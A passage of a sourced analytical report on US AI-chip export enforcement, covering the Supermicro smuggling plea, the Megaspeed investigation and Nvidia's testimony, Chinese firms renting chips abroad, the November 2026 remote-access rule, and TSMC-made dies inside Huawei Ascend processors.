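The August audit is the clearer failure. The defendants allegedly reused some of the same replicas four months later, which suggests that the auditors had not exposed them. It is less certain that the December check failed. Prosecutors call the staging an attempt to pass the inspection and don't say what the officer concluded. Liang wrote that the schemes had deceived federal authorities as well as Supermicro's compliance staff, but did not say whether he meant this visit. Prosecutors filed the indictment only three months later, so investigators may already have suspected Company-1 when the officer arrived. The Justice Department has not disclosed when the investigation began or how agents obtained the camera footage.

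Avellar and Grunewald rated on-site inspection as highly effective, and that rating can still hold after this case if the inspector tests the equipment. A serial number on a sticker identifies at most a box or metal case. The export rules cover the chips inside, and working chips can be in another country while the label stays behind. Attestation would close this gap because a replica lacks the secret key needed to respond.

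### Sun's plea and the coming trial

Sun initially pleaded not guilty alongside Liaw. On 8 October 2026, in a Manhattan court, he changed his plea to guilty on four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods out of the United States, defrauding the government, and obstructing justice. The first three match the March 2026 charges. The obstruction count was new and probably concerns the efforts to mislead investigators or inspectors, but press reports do not specify which acts it covers.

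Sun's plea establishes that there was a conspiracy to divert servers to China and that he took part in it. A conspiracy requires at least two people, but the plea does not prove that Liaw was one of them. It also does not establish the $2.5 billion or $510 million figures, or every detail of the warehouse scene. Those details are more credible now that the man in the camera footage has admitted to obstruction, but the public basis for them is still the indictment.

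Sun could strengthen the case much more by testifying. He pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), but the parties have not disclosed whether he promised to cooperate. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*), about six months after Liaw's trial is due to start. Courts often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until he has testified, so the date would fit a cooperation deal but doesn't prove there is one.

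Liaw is free on a $5 million bond. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the export-control charge and up to five on each of the other two. His trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, but in June his lawyer told the court that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response could produce documents important to the defence. The judge moved the trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The main issue will probably be what Liaw knew about the servers' destination, which Sun's plea alone does not establish.

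Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations about the friendly auditor and the false leases mostly concern him, so while he remains at large, a jury may hear them only as background to the case against Liaw.

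## The investigation of Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that runs data centres and rents out computing power, became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia within three years of its founding. US agents have been investigating it since 2024 over possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Prosecutors have not announced charges against it, but they accuse a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers on its behalf. The public evidence about the company itself comes mostly from a government statement, sworn testimony to Congress and reporters' searches of business records.

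### A large buyer with a small office

Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, which Tom's Hardware describes as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. In October 2025, The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed had split from the gaming business in 2023 and since bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Times reporters found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday.

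Megaspeed's small office is weak evidence, because the company kept its hardware elsewhere, including at sites in Malaysia. A more troubling finding came from Bloomberg in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity could account for. Supermicro's compliance staff had raised a similar question about Company-1, which allegedly answered with false leases. Buyers sometimes store servers for months while they wait for a site, so Megaspeed's mismatch justified an on-site count of the machines but did not prove that they had gone to China.

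Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirements were due to take effect on that date, so even an honest operator would have hurried to buy before then.

Investigators were considering whether Megaspeed had moved chips into China without a licence. They were also considering whether it had a Chinese headquarters or parent company, which could have made the sales unlawful even if every server stayed in Malaysia. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had close ties to Chinese technology companies, but having Chinese customers would not by itself establish a violation, because renting them computing power from chips abroad was generally lawful at the time.

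### The official timeline

The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who is not related to him. US intelligence officials suspect her of passing information to Beijing, which China denies. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

On 16 November the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement that gave this sequence of events:

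- In 2024 Commerce opened an inquiry into Megaspeed after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- In the same month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang.
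- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement is good evidence that these steps took place, but it does not describe the suspicious activity, report what the agents found, or make any finding against the company. It places the check "at Megaspeed" without specifying whether the agents visited its Singapore office or a site that was supposed to hold the servers.

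Megaspeed bought most of its hardware after the inquiry had begun. BIS could have stopped sales by putting the company on the Entity List, or by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which tells a seller that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says BIS did neither (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Either step could have alerted Megaspeed to the investigation, which might explain the delay, but the joint statement does not give that reason. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

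Nvidia knew that Commerce had carried out post-shipment checks on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). It therefore knew of official interest in the company before the rush of orders in spring 2025, although officials also make such checks on buyers they do not suspect.

### Nvidia's approach to the agents

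A week before the joint statement, The New York Times had reported that Commerce stopped its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents running it. According to the summary in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Teter emailed the agents in August 2025 and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case by the book. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

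In the joint statement, the departments said they wanted to correct "inaccurate information" in press reports, but they did not identify the errors. They neither confirmed nor denied Teter's emails or the pause. They said the Justice Department took the lead after the June check, whereas the Times reported that the handover followed the August emails. The two timelines are compatible if the Justice Department joined in the summer and asked BIS to stand back later. The accounts would then differ mainly on the reason for the handover, and the documents that could settle that question are not public.

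Teter confirmed part of the newspaper's account when House investigators questioned him under oath on 2 December. According to the Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), he learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and the lawyer, then to Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about a live investigation.

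Teter said one "must consider the possibility" when asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to Alice Huang. His testimony establishes that a supplier approached the investigators after one of its customers had raised the matter with its executives, but not that the approach caused the pause.

### The unopened boxes

Teter also contradicted the official timeline, testifying that he ordered the block on Megaspeed in October 2025, four months later than the departments had said. He was "only sure that we did it in October", Inquisitr reported, and he did not believe that either department had consulted Nvidia before giving the June date. Nvidia's own spokesperson had told the Financial Times in November 2026 that the block dated from June. If the block began in October, Nvidia could have kept supplying Megaspeed through the summer, after the government's end-use check. It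 is not known whether it did, and Jensen Huang testified that Megaspeed was a small customer by the time of the block.

Nvidia's witnesses agree more closely on why the company stopped sales. Teter said that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff open crates at its Malaysian facilities because, it said, the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. He decided to stop sales because he could not see everything. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that servers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months, and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

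Inspectors at the warehouse in the Supermicro case allegedly saw replicas in real packaging, while Nvidia's staff at Megaspeed apparently saw packaging and could not look inside. The refusal to let them look is a clear warning sign, and Nvidia eventually treated it as one, but nobody can tell from a closed crate whether the server is still there. Teter acknowledged that his team had not physically verified every processor at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion.

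The block may have had a large gap, because Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told its server makers, who sell to customers in South-East Asia, that Megaspeed was on the list. A server maker unaware of the block could have filled a Megaspeed order in good faith. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not supply a server maker if Nvidia knows that the server maker will sell to a cloud company diverting chips.

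Teter and Jensen Huang disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Huang told the House committees on 1 December that he learned of it "quite a bit later". Teter testified the next day that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision. Both were under oath, and at least one gave an inaccurate account, possibly because of a faulty memory.

### Nvidia's changing account of smuggling

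In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He was not under oath, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) notes. When he was questioned under oath on 1 December 2026, he declined to say whether he stood by that remark, but said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

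Jensen Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips but was still investigating whether the company or its affiliates had. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he replied, "It was not a lie," and added that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His statement about Megaspeed is narrower than his 2025 claim, which covered diversion by anyone.

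By then there was little doubt that smugglers were moving Nvidia's chips, since Hsu in Houston and Sun in New York had pleaded guilty to diversion schemes. Huang's concession matters more for Nvidia's legal position. Now that the company has sworn that smuggling is happening, it will find it harder to treat the next unexplained order as harmless.

In his prepared statement for the House interview, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". Under the EAR, a seller can have "knowledge" without such a belief, so his statement could be true without settling whether Nvidia had "knowledge" in the legal sense.

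Huang's testimony gave the committees little help with that question. He did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done, or why it had stopped selling. He answered "I do not recall" 138 times, by the count in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The sales and compliance records would be better evidence than his memory, and the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, 2026).

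On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to run software that tracks where its chips are.

### Servers in China

Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found no processors, only server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, according to a senior Indonesian official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The official, who spoke anonymously, said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet.

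The empty racks are weak evidence for that claim. Soeriaatmadja describes a search of the subsidiary's office in Jakarta, where few companies would install AI servers. Megaspeed also rents space in an industrial estate outside the city, and Indonesian police did not answer his questions about a search there. The account of shipments to China comes from one unnamed person describing what others believe.

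Reporters have found better physical evidence in Chinese loan records. Chinese companies that borrow against equipment register it in filings with the central bank, and some list servers by serial number. The New York Times looked up the numbers on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, to identify the servers' processors. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), The Straits Times' republication of the story, reports that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips had reached three companies with ties to Huang and her family. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which the United States bars exporters from selling to China. A man who appears to be Huang's husband chaired one of the companies until 2024.

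Bloomberg had earlier traced a Blackwell rack to a Shanghai data centre linked to her. The company that pledged the rack for a $14 million loan described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte then said that the server found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia (TechSpot, 2026, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*).

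These findings are strong evidence that restricted servers reached China, because they come from the borrowers' paperwork and, for the Shanghai machine, from its manufacturer. The evidence linking the servers to Megaspeed is much weaker. It depends on Alice Huang's family and business connections, and no published record shows that Megaspeed ever owned the machines. Supermicro says it does not do business with the companies the Times named, so its servers presumably reached them through someone else.

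Investigators could test the link by comparing the serial numbers of the servers that Megaspeed bought with the Chinese loan filings, if they can obtain those numbers from sales records. Gigabyte was able to say where it had sent one server, and BIS asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025. Megaspeed has meanwhile announced an audit to account for all its restricted processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit would be convincing only if the auditors opened the servers to check that the processors were inside.

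## Chinese firms using restricted chips outside China

The Megaspeed investigators want to know whether restricted servers moved into China. A Chinese company can also use such servers abroad, either by renting computing power from a data-centre operator in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan, or by having a foreign subsidiary buy and run the chips. The first arrangement, in which the company uses someone else's chips in another country over a network, is called remote access.

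US law has treated selling chips and renting them very differently, though engineers in Shanghai may notice little difference. A sale to a Chinese-owned subsidiary has needed a licence since November 2023, while renting mostly needed none until 19 November 2026. The rentals described below therefore do not appear to have been diversion when the parties agreed to them, because no rule clearly forbade them.

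### Rentals on record

In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a deal in Jakarta in which Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers for about $100 million. The racks hold 72 Blackwell chips each, about 2,300 in total. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server company partly owned by the Chinese group Inspur. Indosat owned the servers, and its customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that planned to use them for AI in finance and drug research.

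A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to most of a group of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka. Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that had previously worked in marketing data, bought and ran the hardware. The contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion.

ByteDance's plans were larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian operator, to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Aolani would own the hardware, which would cost more than $2.5 billion. If the plan went ahead, the deal would involve about five times as many chips as Hsu agreed to buy in the Houston smuggling scheme.

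Less is public about Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory that makes the Kimi models. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. This is some evidence of how heavily Moonshot relies on those chips, but the estimate comes from people with an interest in how strict the rules are.

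Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese companies belong on this list too, whatever the investigation finds.

### Why renting was lawful

The EAR control the movement of hardware, software and technical information. A customer who rents a server receives only the results of a computation, so BIS had held since 2009 that renting was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server was not an export as long as the user could not download the program or obtain its code or licence key.

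The operator still had to buy the chips lawfully, but an ordinary company in Indonesia, Malaysia or Japan could do so without a licence, so no step in the arrangement needed official permission.

How far this reasoning protects past deals is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely. The wording of the older requirement may also weaken the operators' position, because it covers chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent. A prosecutor could argue that an operator who fills a building with servers for a single Chinese tenant has bought them for that tenant. The operator could reply that BIS had said for 17 years that renting was outside the rules.

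### Subsidiaries and the guidance of 31 May 2026

Chinese firms that wanted to own chips abroad faced a clearer prohibition until the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the 2023 licence requirement, the part covering the strongest chips, to another section of the EAR. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, exporters began to ask whether the moved part had lapsed too. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy Blackwell chips without a licence but would still need one for some weaker chips, because the Diffusion Rule had not moved the part covering those.

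On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance in which it confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement on sales to buyers with a Chinese parent. It reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had lifted restrictions only on sales to other buyers.

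Lawyers mostly accepted the guidance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats it as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* concludes that the requirement had stayed in force throughout. Beijing criticised the guidance, but Liu's *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) found that lawyers saw it as a clarification rather than a new curb.

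Others thought the gap had been real. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* attributed the "opening" to the Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement. Trump administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had let Chinese firms buy the chips, according to Tech Times' summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

BIS has the better legal case, since suspending a rule's new requirements does not obviously suspend an old one that the rule had only moved. But there could still have been a gap in practice, because an exporter who believed the requirement had lapsed would have shipped without applying, and BIS would have had no application to refuse. Any such exporter may have broken the law without knowing it, and BIS referred in its guidance to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. NTD reported that it was unclear how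 many chips had been shipped that year.

In the guidance, BIS also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they need not stop using, storing or servicing the chips they already had.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule controls remote access without redefining a rental as an export. BIS still controls the chip, but the need for a licence now depends on who will use it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. The 2023 requirement already covers these companies, which are Russian and Iranian as well as Chinese. The new requirement applies to overseas data centres in every country, not only the five where BIS saw a high risk of diversion.

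"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips. For the H200, with a TPP of 15,832, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre that supplies Chinese companies with 758 H200s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, is just over the threshold. Those servers would be worth roughly $27 million at the price in the EarthMade indictment. Blackwell chips score higher, so fewer of them reach the limit. Even if each Blackwell chip counted only as much as an H200, INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would be about three times the threshold, Tencent's Osaka site up to 20 times, and ByteDance's planned Malaysian capacity more than 45 times. A small start-up could still rent a few hundred chips, but the large deals that made remote access controversial would exceed the threshold.

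Several provisions, which Morrison Foerster sets out, make the threshold harder to avoid:

- It applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as a unified whole.
- It applies to later changes of use. If an operator buys chips for local customers and then rents them to Chinese ones above the threshold, that change needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.
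- An exporter cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made goods with a small share of American parts. A US-origin chip stays under control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

Operators who were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also gives some shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period.

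BIS will judge applications case by case. That is more lenient than its treatment of sales of the same chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, which still face a presumption of denial under the January 2026 rule. A Chinese firm may therefore have a better chance of getting approval to rent a large cluster than to buy one. This makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a tenant but cannot easily take back a server it has sold.

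### Who must check, and who is exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by parties in D:5 countries or Macau. An exporter knows the data centre operator but not necessarily its tenants, who may sign up months after the servers arrive. The operator knows who pays for the machines, but a tenant can be an intermediary that resells the computing power. BIS anticipated this by also covering "indirect" access, so checking the name in the rental contract may not be enough.

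The main penalty for an operator abroad that ignores the rule may be losing future chip supplies. This is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy each new Nvidia generation, but a weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it needs or expects to obtain more through others. BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and has named import restrictions and Entity List designations among the possible consequences.

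The largest exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than other advanced AI. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos.

The exemption for buyers with a US parent covers only the separate licence requirement for the five high-risk countries. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore import chips without a licence, but it still needs one to rent a large cluster to Tencent. The exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

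### Objections, and the bill in Congress

In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The drafting matters because BIS must now interpret and enforce a rule that others wrote. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late on Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Megaspeed scandal may have sped up the rule but did not prompt it. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* shows that officials were preparing it by August, three months before Jensen Huang resigned.

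China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be the main issues for companies, which can comment until 19 January 2027. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it would help an honest operator show it is under the limit, but it also means that how an operator divides its network could determine whether it needs a licence.

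In 2025, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that cloud services gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. The bill would regulate rentals more directly by bringing remote access itself within US export controls, whereas the November rule covers rentals only by controlling the chips used to provide them. A statute would also be harder to undo than the November rule, which a later administration could stop enforcing, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule.

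### What filings and press reports show about use

Enforcing the November rule requires knowing how much computing power a Chinese customer rents and whether the customer uses it for something other than recommendations. Public records are fairly good on the amount of computing power but poor on how it is used.

Listed operators such as Datasection must disclose large purchases and contracts to their shareholders, and they risk penalties if the figures are false. These filings can establish how many chips a company bought and how much income it expects from them, but they often omit the customer's name. Journalists then supply the name, usually from anonymous sources. In the case of Tencent in Osaka, the evidence that the hardware exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that Tencent is the user.

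Chip counts and contract values also measure only what a customer arranged to use. A tenant may leave much of its capacity idle or never take delivery of it. The figures for ByteDance in Malaysia described a plan. INF Tech likewise said only that it intended to do finance and drug research, and nobody outside the company and its operator can confirm what the Jakarta servers have run.

ByteDance is the hardest case for the recommender exception because it trains large AI models as well as recommending videos, and the same chips can do either job. To tell the two uses apart, an auditor would need the operator's records of which machines worked together, for how long and at what load, since training a large model typically occupies many chips on one task for weeks. Even those records might not be enough, because a company can train a large recommender system in much the same way.

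## TSMC-made dies found inside Huawei processors

Huawei obtained controlled dies from the foundry itself, whereas smugglers and offshore tenants deal in finished chips. The United States barred Huawei from TSMC's factories in 2020, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since September of that year. Yet TSMC made the main dies in many of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, apparently to fill orders from another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denies any link to Huawei. No court has heard the matter, but the evidence that TSMC made the dies is unusually good because a laboratory can take a processor apart and examine them.

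### How the case came to light

In mid-October 2024, The Information reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made smartphone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC replied that it obeyed the law and would act promptly on any sign of a problem, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Days later, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart for its clients, had found a TSMC-made die in an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's most advanced AI processors. The report cited people familiar with the teardown.

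That same week, TSMC had indicated that it caught a proxy trying to order the 910B and refused the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. TSMC may well have refused that order, but the die TechInsights examined meant it had filled another. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo.

In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips of the 7-nanometre generation or newer to China, according to Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List, and BIS told foundries to presume that advanced chips need a licence.

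### What a teardown examines

A teardown laboratory opens the processor's package and photographs the dies inside. The photographs show how many computing cores there are and where the memory connections run. This layout identifies the design but not the factory that made the die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the 910B with those of the original Ascend 910 and found that the newer die had fewer cores, but still credited the 910B to SMIC, China's largest foundry.

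To identify the foundry that made a die, analysts usually cut through it and measure its finest structures under an electron microscope. Foundries differ in details such as transistor spacing, even for chips of the same generation, so analysts can compare their measurements with chips of known origin. In the listing for its report on the original Ascend 910, TechInsights says it examined features including the manufacturing process, the stack of metal layers and the memory cells. It assigned the chip to TSMC's N7+ process.

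Heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reports that TechInsights attributed the 910B's main die to a different TSMC process, N7HPC, a 7-nanometre variant for high clock speeds. The packaging also resembled TSMC's, but the analysts suspected it was a Chinese copy. By this analysis, TSMC made the die and another company probably mounted it beside the memory.

Among the first reports, heise online's *Surprise* listed two possible explanations besides new production by TSMC. Huawei might have been using dies it had stored since 2020, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. Both now seem unlikely. Dies stored since 2020 would have had the original design, which TSMC made on N7+ rather than N7HPC. TechInsights could also tell the two foundries apart, since it had used the same method to trace a Huawei smartphone processor to SMIC.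 TSMC's notice to the authorities concerned a chip it had made for a customer, which also points to new production.

A teardown can show who made the dies in the processors that the laboratory opened, but not how many other processors contain dies from the same maker. Chinese cloud companies reportedly received 910Bs from 2022, while a House committee dates Sophgo's deliveries to 2023 and 2024, so some early units probably contained dies from another source. A teardown also can't show who paid for the dies, how many companies handled them on the way to Huawei, or what TSMC's staff knew. Unnamed people in industry and government identified Sophgo, telling Reuters that the chip it had ordered matched the one in the 910B.

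### How another company can order a barred firm's chip

A foundry works from a design file and knows only the customer who submits it. A proxy for a barred firm can submit that firm's design as its own, pay for the wafers and take delivery. TSMC would have no reason to connect such an order to Huawei. According to TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), industry sources said that Huawei had used proxy firms in this way to get round the sanctions.

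The House Select Committee on China (2026) states that Sophgo was Huawei's front company. In a letter to BIS, committee chairman John Moolenaar wrote that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. He added that, before 2025, front companies could lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user. Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that, since November 2026, foundries may no longer rely on the specifications a customer supplies. Sophgo's statements to TSMC are not public.

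Sophgo denied the allegation on its website in October 2024 and said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it had nothing to do with the Huawei case. Shilov, in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, writes that the company denied direct business links. That denial could be true if another intermediary stood between Sophgo and Huawei. TSMC leaves that possibility open, warning investors that its customers "or third parties" may divert chips. Neither company has published Sophgo's report. US officials did not have to prove their case in court before adding Sophgo to the Entity List.

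### What TSMC could have noticed

A foundry knows the size of every die it prints, even if the customer misstates what the chip does. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each of the two main dies in the Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor, measures about 665 square millimetres. TSMC says the 910C contains the same die that TechInsights found in the 910B. The die is more than three-quarters the size of the largest that a foundry can print in one piece, which is about 850 square millimetres. Chips of that size are expensive and usually go into data centres.

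A rough calculation shows how far the die exceeded the control threshold. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe a Huawei system in which 384 Ascend 910Cs together deliver about 300,000 teraflops on 16-bit numbers. Each 910C has two dies:

300,000 ÷ 384 ÷ 2 ≈ 391 teraflops per die

391 × 16 ≈ 6,250 TPP

The limit for a data-centre chip is 4,800. Dividing the score by the die's area gives a performance density of about 9.4, also well above the 5.92 at which the second test applies. The die therefore crossed the threshold by itself, before any packaging.

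TSMC argues that a foundry may be unable to check such figures independently, and the calculation above uses the performance of a finished system that did not exist when TSMC took the orders. But the die's size and purpose should have prompted the question. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made the design for any company headquartered in China because it was for AI. On this argument, TSMC did not need to discover Huawei's role, because even if Sophgo had wanted the chip for itself, TSMC would still have needed a US licence to make such a powerful AI chip for a Chinese company.

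The design was a more specific clue, because Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910. TSMC had manufactured that chip until 2020, so it could compare the two. A search for exact copies would have missed the new die, which had fewer cores and used a different process, but an engineer who remembered the earlier chip might still have recognised it.

An AI chip order from Sophgo was more plausible than a property firm's order for Nvidia servers, because Sophgo was known to design AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, along with general-purpose processors. It also appeared to have a strong reason to stay out of trouble, since its reported co-founder, Micree Zhan, runs the cryptocurrency-machine maker Bitmain, which depends on TSMC's factories. The size of the orders was more suspicious. Patel and colleagues put them at about $500 million, a large sum for a specialist chip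 designer.

### Estimates of quantity

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* published the figure in March 2025 with the qualification "if true", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Two million dies would be enough for 1 million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if, as industry sources told CSIS, only about 75% survived packaging.

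A month later Patel and colleagues estimated 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Heim gave Reuters a similar figure, nearly 3 million, but was more cautious about where the dies went, saying they matched Sophgo's design and "likely ended up with Huawei". The CSIS figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the higher ones.

Later repetitions of these figures add little. The House Select Committee on China used the figure "nearly three million" in an April 2026 report, and its August letter cites SemiAnalysis for the $500 million. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, counts more than 3 million dies, but that total covers Chinese companies' AI efforts in general.

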